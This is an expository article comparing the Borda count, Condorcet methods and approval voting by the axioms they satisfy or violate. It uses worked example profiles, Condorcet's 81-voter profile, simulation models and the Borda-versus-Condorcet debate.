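# The Borda Count Compared with Condorcet Methods and Approval Voting by the Axioms They Violate

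## What are the three kinds of rule, and what counts as violating an axiom?

The Borda count is a voting rule for elections with three or more candidates. Each voter ranks all the candidates. On each ballot, a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked lower, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician who described it in a 1770 memoir. Borda was criticising plurality voting, in which each voter names a single candidate. Nurmi (1981) recounts in *On the Properties of Voting Systems* that Borda had noticed that the plurality winner among three candidates can lose a head-to-head majority vote against each of the other two. The French Academy of Sciences used Borda's method for a while to elect its officers.

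Social choice theorists study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They have proposed many voting rules, which they compare mostly through axioms. An axiom is a precise requirement that one might want a voting rule to meet, for instance that a candidate should lose if every voter prefers the same rival. The Borda count and its two most discussed competitors, Condorcet methods and approval voting, each meet some well-known axioms and violate others. Condorcet methods always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if such a candidate exists. In approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates instead of ranking them, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

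The dispute over whether the Borda count or a Condorcet method is better is as old as the rules themselves. The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794) held that a candidate who wins every two-way contest should win the election, but the Borda count sometimes elects someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Condorcet counted how many of these contests a candidate wins, while Borda also considered the margins. The encyclopedia treats the dispute as unsettled. Defenders of Condorcet's winner include Mathias Risse and Steven Brams, and defenders of Borda's include Donald Saari and Michael Dummett.

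### Scoring rules and Condorcet methods

A profile is the full list of voters' ballots in one election, and "ABC" will stand for a ballot that ranks A first, B second and C third. A scoring rule gives fixed points for each position on the ballot and elects the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. Anti-plurality gives one point for every place except the last, which amounts to electing whoever has the fewest last places. With m candidates the Borda points run m−1, m−2 and so on down to 0. (Borda's own scale started at 1. That adds the same constant to everybody's total and changes nothing, so long as voters rank everyone.)

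A candidate's Borda score is also the total number of votes the candidate receives across all two-way contests, if a ballot ranking A above B is counted as a vote for A against B. The Borda count can therefore be computed from a table of two-way vote counts alone, and in this respect it is closer to the Condorcet methods than to other scoring rules such as plurality. Plurality results can't be worked out from such a table. For example, if two voters cast the ballots ABC and CBA, every two-way contest is tied, and the same is true if they cast BAC and CAB. Yet plurality gives a tie between A and C in the first case and between B and C in the second.

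The Condorcet methods start from margins. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other candidate, a Condorcet loser a negative one, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Sometimes there is none. With the three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. What a Condorcet method does with such a cycle is the only thing that distinguishes it from the others:

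- Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the best record of one-to-one wins minus losses.
- Minimax elects the candidate whose worst one-to-one defeat is the smallest.
- Ranked pairs goes through the majority victories from the largest margin to the smallest, keeps each one unless it would close a cycle with those already kept, and elects the candidate left without a defeat.
- Schulze's rule, also called Beat Path, rates a chain of victories by its smallest margin, and elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.
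- Kemeny's rule finds the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, counted pair by pair and voter by voter, and elects the candidate at its top.
- The top cycle, or Smith set, is the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside the group, and all of them tie for the win.
- Stable Voting deletes the weakest victory in every cycle, takes the candidates who are then undefeated, and goes through their pairings with every rival from the largest margin down until it reaches an x and a y such that x would also win the election without y; that x wins.

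Holliday and Pacuit introduced Stable Voting in *Stable Voting* (2021). Unlike the others, it is defined recursively, so finding the winner among five candidates can require finding the winners among several sets of four, and so on down. Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou proved in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) that a shortcut is unlikely, and they put the practical limit at around 25 to 30 candidates. They also sort the family by the information each rule uses from the table. Copeland's rule and the top cycle use only who won each contest, while Kemeny's rule, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Stable Voting also use the margins. Some rules, such as Black's, Nanson's and Baldwin's, build Borda scores into a Condorcet method. Another rule, k-Borda, fills a committee with the k candidates who have the highest Borda scores.

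### One profile under every rule

Suppose three voters cast the ballot ABC and two cast BCA. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. A is therefore the Condorcet winner and C the Condorcet loser.

| Rule | Tally | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 3, B 2, C 0 | A |
| Borda count | A 6, B 7, C 2 | B |
| Anti-plurality | A 3, B 5, C 2 | B |
| Copeland (wins minus losses) | A 2, B 0, C −2 | A |
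| Minimax (worst defeat) | A none, B by 1, C by 5 | A |
| Kemeny (disagreements with the ballots) | ABC 4, BAC 5, BCA 6, other rankings more | A |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, top cycle, Stable Voting | A has no defeat | A |
| Approval, one candidate each | A 3, B 2, C 0 | A |
| Approval, two candidates each | A 3, B 5, C 2 | B |

B wins the Borda count because C is also running. B loses to A by one vote, but B gets five votes against C, while A gets only three. How much this advantage counts depends on the points for second place. If first place is worth 1 point, last place 0 and second place s, then A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3s, so B beats A when s is greater than one third. Plurality sets s at 0, the Borda count at one half, and anti-plurality at 1.

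All the Condorcet methods must agree here. Separating them requires a cycle, such as the one produced by five ballots ABC, four BCA and two CAB. A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. Copeland's rule and the top cycle leave a three-way tie. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Kemeny's rule and Stable Voting all elect A, whose only defeat is the narrowest of the three. The Borda count instead elects B, with 13 points to 12 for A and 8 for C. With more candidates, even the margin-based methods can disagree. *Stable Voting* contains an election in which Stable Voting, Schulze's rule and ranked pairs pick three different winners.

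### Where does a voter stop approving?

Approval voting appears twice in the table, with different winners, although no voter's preferences changed. The main obstacle to any comparison based on rankings is that a ranking does not show where a voter would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ranking and a set of approvals as related aspects of a voter's opinion that "cannot be derived from each other".

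In *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, Brams and Sanver (2005) call an approval ballot sincere if a voter who approves some candidate also approves everyone he or she ranks higher. They exclude the pointless ballot that approves everybody. Each voter in the five-voter profile then has two sincere ballots, the top candidate alone or the top two, which makes 32 combinations. A always gets 3 approvals, while B gets 2 plus one for every ABC voter who also approves B. A therefore wins if none of the three ABC voters approves B, A and B tie if exactly one does, and B wins if two or three do. Of the 32 combinations, A wins in 4, A and B tie in 12, and B wins in 16.

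Brams and Sanver give a general test that shows why C cannot win. A candidate i cannot win exactly when, for some rival j, more voters rank j first and i last than prefer i to j. Here, three voters rank A first and C last, and only two prefer C to A. In general, the test excludes fairly few candidates. Under approval voting with sincere voters, any Condorcet winner can win, as can any candidate whom some scoring rule would elect, and sometimes even a Condorcet loser can win.

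Researchers have disputed whether this is a defect since 1988. Saari and Newenhizen (1988) showed in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* that the same sincere electorate can produce every possible election result, depending on where voters stop approving candidates. Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that this is a virtue, because the stopping point reflects how strongly voters feel, which a ranking leaves out. Saari and Newenhizen answered in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988) that nobody had weighed the drawbacks against that benefit, and that the region of indeterminacy is large. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what the input to an election is. Approval voting looks arbitrary if the input is only a ranking, but it is determinate if the input also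 includes each voter's line of acceptability, which the Borda count ignores.

Approval voting can pass or fail the same axiom depending on which input the axiom refers to, which is awkward for a table of axioms. Nurmi, for example, says it always elects the Condorcet winner when voters are truthful. That is right if every voter sorts the candidates into two classes, good and bad, and approves the good ones, because the difference between two candidates' approval totals then equals their head-to-head margin. The claim is wrong for full rankings, as the last row of the table shows.

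Approval voting becomes a scoring rule if every voter must approve the same number of candidates. With three candidates, one approval each is plurality and two each is anti-plurality, so a study that fixes the number tests one of those rules instead of approval voting. Brams and Sanver also point to a 17-voter profile with three candidates in which neither fixed number elects the Condorcet winner, although voters can elect that candidate by approving different numbers of candidates.

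### Can a rule fail, and how often does it?

A single profile is enough to show that a rule violates an axiom. The five-voter profile, for instance, proves that the Borda count is not Condorcet-consistent. Showing that a rule never violates an axiom requires a proof that covers every possible profile. Most comparisons of voting rules use this yes-or-no test. Its limitation is that it does not distinguish a rule that fails on one contrived profile in a billion from a rule that fails in every third election.

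How often a rule violates an axiom depends on the collection of elections and on which of them are counted in the denominator. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, a study of voting rules learned by neural networks, mark each combination of rule, axiom and profile as satisfied, violated or not applicable, then divide the satisfied cases by the applicable ones. If 900 of 1,000 elections have a Condorcet winner and a rule passes over that candidate in 90 of them, the violation rate is 10 percent of the elections to which the axiom applies and 9 percent of all elections. The difference can be much larger for other axioms. The Pareto principle requires that y not win if every voter prefers x to y, so it applies only when the voters are unanimous about some pair. If 55 voters rank five candidates at random, the chance of even one such pair is below one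 in a quadrillion, so a rule could ignore the principle completely and still have a violation rate of practically zero over all elections.

Checking some axioms requires only a single profile and its winner. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) lists three of these: elect the Condorcet winner, do not elect the Condorcet loser, and respect the Pareto principle. On the five-voter profile, the Borda count violates the first. It satisfies the other two because C, who is both the Condorcet loser and the candidate every voter ranks below B, does not win. Such axioms are usually called intraprofile, a name that *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) traces to Peter Fishburn.

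Interprofile axioms compare the results of two or more elections. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the social choice between x and y depend only on how voters rank x against y. Reinforcement requires that if two separate electorates have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the electorates merge. Participation requires that no voter get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. One profile and its winner are not enough to show a violation of any of these axioms. For example, if the two BCA voters switch to BAC, no voter changes their ranking of A against B, but the Borda scores become A 8, B 7, C 0 and A wins instead of B. Comparing the two profiles shows that the Borda count violates IIA.

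It is still possible to count profile by profile. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) does this by letting a profile fail if any relevant change to it produces a forbidden result, and manages to recast 14 common axioms in this way. The price is the number of changes to check, which varies a great deal:

- For participation by single voters, one removes each voter in turn and recounts. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) sets out the notation for this, and for merging two electorates. Five voters mean five recounts.
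- For reinforcement, one can split the electorate into two groups in every possible way. Five voters allow 15 splits, 55 voters about 18 quadrillion.
- For IIA, one lets every voter reshuffle the whole ballot while keeping x and y in the same order. In the five-voter profile that gives 243 profiles for each pair of candidates. With 55 voters and five candidates it gives a number with 98 digits.

Researchers therefore look for IIA violations by sampling. For each pair of a winner and a loser, Hornischer and Terzopoulou built 256 altered profiles and checked whether the loser ever came to win. Such a search can find a violation but cannot rule one out, so a measured violation rate for IIA is a lower bound and would tend to rise with more sampling. Rates for the Condorcet requirement do not have this problem, so a results table may list two quite different sorts of number side by side.

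### Random electorates

We also need a collection of elections. The ballots can come from real elections or from a random model, and the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of rule.

Impartial culture (IC) makes every ranking equally likely for every voter, independently of the other voters. Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) makes every possible count of ballots by ranking equally likely. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) calls such a count a voting situation. With five voters and three candidates, IC gives 7,776 equally likely profiles, and all the voters agree on the whole ranking in six of them, a chance of 1 in 1,296. IAC gives 252 equally likely counts, of which six are unanimous, a chance of 1 in 42. IAC thus produces more lopsided electorates, though Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) note in their *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational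 Social Choice* that the two models behave much alike unless there are very few candidates.

The other common models put some agreement or structure into the electorate. The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and multiplies a ballot's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1 for each pair of candidates the ballot orders differently. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the reverse of the central ranking disagrees on all three pairs, so it is one eighth as likely as the central ranking. At φ = 1 the model is the same as IC, and at φ = 0 every ballot matches the central ranking. The same φ implies a different level of agreement with five candidates than with fifty, so recent studies often use a rescaled version.

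In the urn model, voters copy each other. The urn starts with one copy of every possible ranking, and each voter draws one and puts it back with some extra copies of it. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) points out that if the number of extra copies equals the number of rankings the urn started with, the second voter has about an even chance of repeating the first voter's ballot. Adding no extra copies gives IC, and adding one gives IAC.

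Spatial models, also called Euclidean models, place voters and candidates at random points on a line, in a square or in a higher-dimensional space. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest.

Boehmer and colleagues surveyed 130 papers from three computer science conferences, all with experiments on ranked ballots. IC appeared in 54.6 percent of them, the Mallows model in 28.5 percent, spatial models in 20 percent and the urn model in 15.3 percent. They call IC highly unrealistic and find it "a bit worrisome" that 16.2 percent of the papers used only IC. But they defend it as a benchmark because it has no parameters to set, so every study that uses it draws from the same distribution.

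Simulating approval ballots also requires deciding which candidates each voter approves. In the approval version of IC, each voter approves each candidate with a fixed probability, which researchers have set anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. In spatial models, researchers more often have each voter approve every candidate within a certain distance, though some have each voter approve a set number of the nearest candidates. Boehmer and colleagues find no established way to make this choice. A simulated violation rate for approval voting therefore depends on this choice as well as on the rule, so two studies can report different rates from identical rankings.

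## Does the Borda count elect the candidate who beats every other one to one?

The Borda count does not always elect the candidate who beats every other one to one. In the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), A beats both rivals but B wins the Borda count. Three of the five voters rank A first, so the Borda count also violates the majority criterion, a weaker requirement that a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first should win. Every Condorcet method meets this criterion, because such a candidate beats every other one to one.

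The Borda count can reject a candidate A even when a large majority prefers A to every other candidate. In the worst case for A, a fraction p of the voters rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. With m candidates, A then gets an average of p(m − 1) points per voter and B gets p(m − 2) + (1 − p)(m − 1), so B is ahead whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. That threshold is two thirds with three candidates and 90 percent with ten. With ten candidates, A can therefore lose by 801 points to 811 even if 89 out of 100 voters rank A first.

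The Borda count can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first because it gives points for second place. Suppose each ballot gives 1, s and 0 points to its first, second and third choices, and a share p of voters ranks A first. In the worst case for A, those voters all rank B second and everyone else ranks B first and A last, so B scores higher whenever p is below 1/(2 − s). This threshold is one half only when s = 0, so plurality is the only scoring rule that meets the majority criterion. Plurality can still fail to elect a Condorcet winner who lacks a majority of first places.

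### Condorcet's 81 voters

In the five-voter profile, A would have won if second place had been worth less than a third of a point. One might therefore hope that some cleverer choice of points always finds the Condorcet winner. Condorcet published a profile in 1785 that rules this out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 30 | ABC |
| 1 | ACB |
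| 29 | BAC |
| 10 | BCA |
| 10 | CAB |
| 1 | CBA |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and B has 39 first places and 31 second places. If first, second and third place earn 1, s and 0 points, A scores 31 + 39s and B scores 39 + 31s. B leads A by 8(1 − s) points and wins for every s below 1, including the Borda count's s = 1/2. At s = 1, which is anti-plurality, A and B tie with 70 points each. A could win outright only if second place earned more points than first.

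The proof extends to more candidates. If the additional candidates are at the bottom of every ballot, in any order, A still beats everybody, and B leads A by eight times the difference between the points for first and second place. Therefore, no scoring rule with decreasing points is Condorcet-consistent. Peter Fishburn proved a stronger theorem in 1974. For any m ≥ 3 candidates, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every scoring rule.

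A small change to Condorcet's profile shows why no choice of points can help. Replace one ABC, one BCA and one CAB ballot with one ACB, one CBA and one BAC. Each candidate gives up one first, one second and one third place and gets one of each back, so all scores stay the same under every scoring rule. But B now beats A by 41 to 40 and C by 68 to 13, which makes B the Condorcet winner. A scoring rule uses only the number of times each candidate appears in each position. It can't tell these two profiles apart, and so it must get at least one of them wrong. (Saari thinks that B deserves to win the original profile too, because in his view ballots that form a cycle should cancel out.)

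### Why the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser

The Borda count does offer a partial guarantee, which follows from an identity between scores and margins. Suppose there are n voters and m candidates, and N(x, y) of the voters prefer x to y. The remaining n − N(x, y) prefer y to x, so the margin of x over y is 2N(x, y) − n. The Borda score of x is the sum of N(x, y) over all m − 1 rivals. Adding up the margins therefore gives

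2 × (Borda score of x) − n(m − 1) = sum of x's margins.

Each ballot hands out m(m − 1)/2 points to m candidates, so the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. The left side of the identity is then twice the distance between x's score and the average. For Condorcet's 81 voters, the average is 81 and n(m − 1) is 162:

| Candidate | Margins | Sum of margins | Borda score | 2 × score − 162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
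| A | +1 over B, +39 over C | 40 | 101 | 40 |
| B | −1 against A, +57 over C | 56 | 109 | 56 |
| C | −39 against A, −57 against B | −96 | 33 | −96 |

A Condorcet winner has only positive margins and so always scores above average, while a Condorcet loser has only negative margins and always scores below average. Somebody must score at least the average, so a Condorcet loser can never win the Borda count. The argument also covers ties, because a candidate who loses to at least one rival and at best ties with the others still scores below average, as *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) points out.

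The guarantee for Condorcet winners is much weaker. Under the Borda count, a Condorcet winner always scores above average and so cannot finish last, but Fishburn's theorem shows that it can finish next to last.

Borda objected that plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other one to one. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, retell his example of 21 voters, of whom eight cast the ballot ABC, seven BCA and six CBA. A wins under plurality with 8 votes, yet loses to both B and C by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is the weakest. Under the Borda count, B wins with 28 points, against 19 for C and 16 for A.

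Fishburn and Gehrlein showed in 1976 that no other scoring rule has this guarantee. The proof for three candidates is short. Two opposite ballots, such as BAC and CAB, leave every one-to-one contest tied. If first, second and third place earn 1, s and 0 points, A gets 2s points from these ballots, and B and C get 1 each. These totals are equal only if s is one half, as in the Borda count.

- If s is greater than one half, A gains 2s − 1 on both rivals with every such pair. Take enough pairs and add one BCA ballot. A now loses both contests by one vote but still has the highest total. For anti-plurality, two pairs and one extra ballot suffice, and A wins with 4 points to 3 and 3.
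- If s is less than one half, combine the opposite ballots ABC and CBA with the opposite ballots ACB and BCA. A gets 2 points from the four, and B and C get 1 + 2s each. Again, take enough copies and add one BCA ballot. For plurality, nine voters suffice, and A wins with 4 votes to 3 and 2.

The same trick shows that the Borda count is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last, a result John Smith stated in 1973. For instance, if s is less than one half, many pairs of BAC and CAB ballots put A last, and adding one ABC ballot makes A the Condorcet winner while leaving A in last place.

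A scoring rule with nearly Borda's points is, on average, nearly as safe from electing a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations for three candidates and 101 voters in which the chance of electing a Condorcet loser, when one exists, is 4.7 percent for plurality and 0.1 percent for s = 0.4. But they also prove that for any scoring rule other than Borda's and any second scoring rule, there is a profile where the first elects a Condorcet loser and the second doesn't. So even s = 0.499 does worse than plurality on some profiles.

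A Condorcet-consistent rule can still elect a Condorcet loser, because Condorcet-consistency only restricts the outcome when there is a Condorcet winner. Consider nine voters with the ballots ABCD, ABDC, three BCAD, CDAB, DABC and two DCAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 votes to 3, and all three beat D by 5 to 4, so D is the Condorcet loser. Minimax elects D because D's worst defeat is by one vote, while every other candidate has a defeat by three. The Borda count gives D 12 points and the others 14 each, so D loses. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Stable Voting never elect a Condorcet loser, because a candidate who beats nobody can't be part of a cycle, so none of that candidate's defeats are cancelled. Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and the top cycle never elect one either.

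### When do the two winners coincide?

The Borda count fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if another candidate wins by much larger margins against the rest of the field. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), a paper on learning from repeated comparisons, shows that a Condorcet winner always has the highest Borda score under a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. The condition requires that whenever x beats or ties y and y beats or ties z, x's share of the vote against z is at least as large as both x's share against y and y's share against z.

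The proof compares a Condorcet winner A with any rival B by their results against each third candidate C. If B beats C, then by the condition A does at least as well against C as B does. If B loses to C, A does better than B because A beats C. A also beats B directly, so A's total is higher.

Both profiles in which the Borda count fails to elect the Condorcet winner violate the condition. In the five-voter profile, B gets 100 percent of the vote against C, while A gets only 60 percent. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, the figures are 85 and 74 percent. The condition sounds reasonable if some candidates are better than others and voters make random mistakes. It is less plausible if a candidate has a loyal majority and a hostile minority, as A does in the five-voter profile.

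### What approval voting guarantees

If voters only divide the candidates into good and bad, and approve the good ones, the difference between two candidates' approval totals equals the margin between them one to one. Approval voting therefore always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The majorities follow the order of the totals, so they can't form a cycle, and a candidate with more approvals than anyone else must be the Condorcet winner.

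The guarantee depends on letting voters approve as many candidates as they like. Suppose one voter likes only A, four like only B, and four like both A and C. A is the Condorcet winner and wins with 5 approvals to 4 each for B and C. If each voter may name only one candidate and the last group splits evenly between A and C, B wins with 4 votes to 3 for A and 2 for C.

The Borda count can also go wrong here if it forces voters to rank candidates they consider equal. If the four B voters write BCA, the four who like A and C write CAB and the remaining voter writes ABC, then C wins with 12 points, against 9 for B and 6 for A. If the Borda count instead accepts tied ranks and splits the points equally among the tied candidates, it elects A. With two-level preferences, this version always elects the same candidates as approval voting, because each candidate's sum of margins is m times that candidate's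 approvals minus the total approvals of all candidates. The Condorcet methods also elect A if their ballots allow ties, so approval voting's advantage here is a simpler ballot.

The guarantee no longer holds when voters have three or more levels of preference. Suppose 99 voters rank the candidates ABC and approve both A and B, and one voter ranks them BCA and approves only B. B wins by 100 approvals to 99, although all voters but one rank A first. The Borda count with three candidates can never override a majority of more than two thirds, but approval voting has no such limit. Defenders of approval voting can answer that B is acceptable to everybody in this election. Whether that justifies passing over A depends on how much the 99 voters prefer A to B, which approval ballots do not record.

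Approval voting can also elect a Condorcet loser. This happens when three voters with the rankings ABDC, BCDA and CADB each approve their top three candidates. D gets 3 approvals and every other candidate gets 2, but D loses to each of them by two votes to one. The Borda count puts D last, with 3 points, while the others get 5 each.

### Should a majority always prevail?

Borda's defenders accept all of this arithmetic. They deny that a Condorcet winner ought to win in the first place.

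The argument for electing the Condorcet winner extends majority rule, which hardly anyone objects to in two-candidate elections, to each pairing of the winner with a rival. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, in a primer that recommends Condorcet voting, calls this the majority will principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a Condorcet winner is stable, because no challenger could defeat that candidate by majority vote. If B took office after the five-voter election, the three voters who prefer A could vote B out the next day. On this view, anyone who overrides those three voters owes them a justification.

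The primer also appeals to the principle that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes, but this principle doesn't clearly favour Condorcet's side. In the five-voter profile, two voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B looks like the compromise.

Defenders of the Borda count appeal to strength of support. *A characterization of Black's voting rule* (Barberà and Bossert, 2025) makes the disagreement precise by breaking down the comparison between two Borda scores. Each voter who prefers x to y gives x one point, plus another for every candidate ranked between them. Points for y are counted the same way, and the difference between the two totals equals the difference between the Borda scores. In the five-voter profile, A gets 3 points against B, because no ABC ballot has anyone between them. B gets 2 points for the two BCA ballots and 2 more because C stands between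 B and A on both, so B leads by 4 to 3. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, A gets 41 + 1 points and B gets 40 + 10, so B leads by 8.

If no voter ranks anyone between A and B, the Borda count and a majority vote order the two the same way. The dispute is therefore about whether the candidates ranked between them should affect the result between A and B. Borda's defenders say that a voter who ranks B first and A last probably cares more about the choice between them than a voter who ranks A first and B second, and that a majority vote ignores this difference.

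Suppose every voter's value for each of three candidates is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A voter's favourite is then worth three quarters on average, the middle candidate one half and the last one quarter. These values are equally spaced, as Borda points are, so given only the rankings, the Borda winner has the highest expected total value. This is a reasonable defence of the Borda count for someone who knows nothing else about the voters.

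It can still be badly wrong about any particular electorate. In the five-voter profile, suppose the three ABC voters value A at 100, B at 10 and C at 0, while the two BCA voters value B at 100, C at 95 and A at 90. A's total value is 480 and B's is 230, yet B wins the Borda count. In *Balancing Democracy*, an earlier version of a paper published in 2024, Nitzan and Nitzan concede that the values the Borda count attributes to voters are arbitrary. These values depend only on rank and are the same for every voter.

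Another objection is that ranks measure strength of support only relative to the candidates who are running. If C drops out of the five-voter election, B loses the two extra points and A wins by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), Risse quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's reply to this kind of objection. Dummett granted that the Borda count is a rough measure of strength, but argued that it becomes less crude as the number of options grows. New options are bound to change the result sometimes, and anyone who calls this a fatal defect has already assumed that majorities should decide.

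The reply works only if the options cover the range of opinion reasonably evenly. Ten near-copies of C ranked between B and A would add ten points to B on each BCA ballot without adding any evidence of how strongly those voters prefer B to A.

Risse thinks that neither side can refute the other. He defends a majority-based method that selects the same rankings as Kemeny's rule, but doesn't claim that it is the only reasonable one. In his view, Kemeny's rule is meant to find the ranking with the most support in one-to-one votes, while the Borda count is meant to find the candidate with the most support across rankings. He also criticises both sides for often rejecting a rule because of one odd-looking result, without asking whether the reasons for the rule make that result acceptable.

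Risse's point holds even if everyone agrees that an election is a search for the right answer. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter independently gets each two-way comparison right with the same probability, above one half. Kemeny's rule then finds the ranking most likely to be correct. But if voters are right only slightly more than half the time, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best. People with the same evidence can therefore reasonably choose different rules, depending on whether they want one winner or a full ranking.

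Ambühl and Bernheim (2024), in *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, earlier titled *Interpreting the Will of the People*, ran experiments on how people think a group can fairly combine its members' rankings. Few participants followed the majority, while rules that promote compromise were common. Participants also inferred from the ranks how much each person would be giving up, an inference the Borda count relies on. This weakens the idea that majority rule is everyone's default and that only departures from it need defending, though it doesn't show that the inference is correct.

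### Can the two principles be weighed against each other?

Some researchers have tried to compare the two kinds of violation on a common scale. *Condorcet vs. Borda in light of a dual majoritarian approach* (2011) concluded that the better rule depends on how much weight one gives each problem. In *Balancing democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) give the two principles equal weight and measure how badly each rule violates the principle it neglects.

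Their measures apply to any two candidates whom majority rule and the Borda count put in opposite orders. The cost of following the Borda count is the majority's lead in votes divided by the size of the majority. The cost of following the majority is the difference between the two Borda scores divided by the higher score. For A and B in the two profiles above, this gives:

| Profile | Cost of following the majority | Cost of following the Borda count | Lower cost |
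|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters | 1/7, or 14 percent | 1/3, or 33 percent | Majority |
| Condorcet's 81 voters | 8/109, or 7 percent | 1/41, or 2 percent | Borda count |

The verdict on the 81 voters is intuitive, since A has a majority of only one vote. Nitzan and Nitzan found that majority rule did better than the Borda count over many simulated electorates. When they used plurality scores to measure strength of preference, they also found that plurality did better than majority rule. This is surprising because plurality can elect a Condorcet loser and counts only first places as support.

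One reason to doubt the scale is that its starting point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to the points for every position never changes a Borda result, but it does change the loss from following the majority, because it makes the higher score larger without affecting the difference. If the 81 voters give 5, 4 and 3 points instead of 2, 1 and 0, that loss falls from 8/109 to 8/352, or 2.3 percent. The loss from following the Borda count stays at 2.4 percent, so the comparison now favours the majority instead, although the voters' rankings are the same. Nitzan and Nitzan report that their findings also hold if they use the ratio of the two scores, but that ratio depends on the same starting point.

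## What happens when voters agree, electorates merge or supporters are added?

The Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle, which bars y from winning if every voter prefers x to y. In that case every ballot gives x at least one point more than y, so with n voters x leads y by at least n points. The same reasoning applies to every scoring rule in which a higher place always earns more points. Anti-plurality violates the principle because it counts only last places. If every voter ranks A first, B second and C third, A and B tie for the win with no last places, even though every voter prefers A to B.

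Approval voting can produce the same tie. Suppose all voters rank the candidates ABC and approve both A and B. Then A and B tie for first, and B could win on a coin toss although everybody prefers A. If voters are sincere, B can't beat A outright, because everyone who approves B also approves A, and A finishes ahead if even one voter approves A but not B. Defenders of approval voting can also say that the ballots in this example show no unanimous preference for A over B. If every voter approves one candidate and nobody approves another, the second certainly loses.

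Among the Condorcet methods, the top cycle can include a candidate in its winning set even when every voter prefers the same other candidate. On the three ballots BCDA, CDAB and ABCD, every voter prefers C to D. But D beats A, A beats B and B beats C, each by two votes to one, so the cycle includes all four candidates and D is in the winning set. The Borda count gives C 6 points, B 5, A 4 and D 3.

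The other Condorcet methods from the first section satisfy the principle. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Stable Voting cancel a victory only if it is the weakest, or tied for weakest, in a cycle. Any cycle that includes a unanimous victory also includes a weaker one, because otherwise every voter would have to rank the candidates in a circle. Unanimous victories therefore survive. Under Copeland's rule, C beats D and does at least as well as D against every other candidate, so C has the better record.

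### Two electorates that agree

Reinforcement requires that when two electorates have winners in common, exactly those candidates win after the electorates merge. The Borda count satisfies this because it adds scores, so a candidate with the highest score in both electorates has the highest total, and any candidate who does not win in both has a lower total. The same argument works for every scoring rule, and for approval voting if voters approve the same candidates before and after the merger.

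Condorcet methods can't satisfy it. Take the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA) and add six voters, two each with the ballots ACB, CBA and BAC:

| | Five voters | Six added voters | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 2–4 | 5–6 |
| A against C | 3–2 | 4–2 | 7–4 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 2–4 | 7–4 |
| Condorcet winner | A | none | B |
| Borda scores of A, B, C | 6, 7, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 12, 13, 8 |

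Replacing A with C, C with B and B with A leaves the six added ballots unchanged as a group. A rule that ignores the names of voters (anonymity) and of candidates (neutrality) must therefore declare a three-way tie between A, B and C on those ballots. A wins in the first group and ties for the win in the second, so reinforcement requires A alone to win in the 11-voter profile. But B is the Condorcet winner in that profile, so no anonymous, neutral and Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy reinforcement.

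Condorcet methods still violate reinforcement if the three-way tie is broken. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, credit Keyvan Kardel with a nine-voter argument that shows this. Six voters split evenly among the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. At least one candidate must win, and by symmetry we can call a winner A. Of three more voters, two vote ACB and one votes CAB, so A is their Condorcet winner. Reinforcement then requires A to win among all nine, but C beats both A and B by 5 votes to 4, so a Condorcet method must elect C alone.

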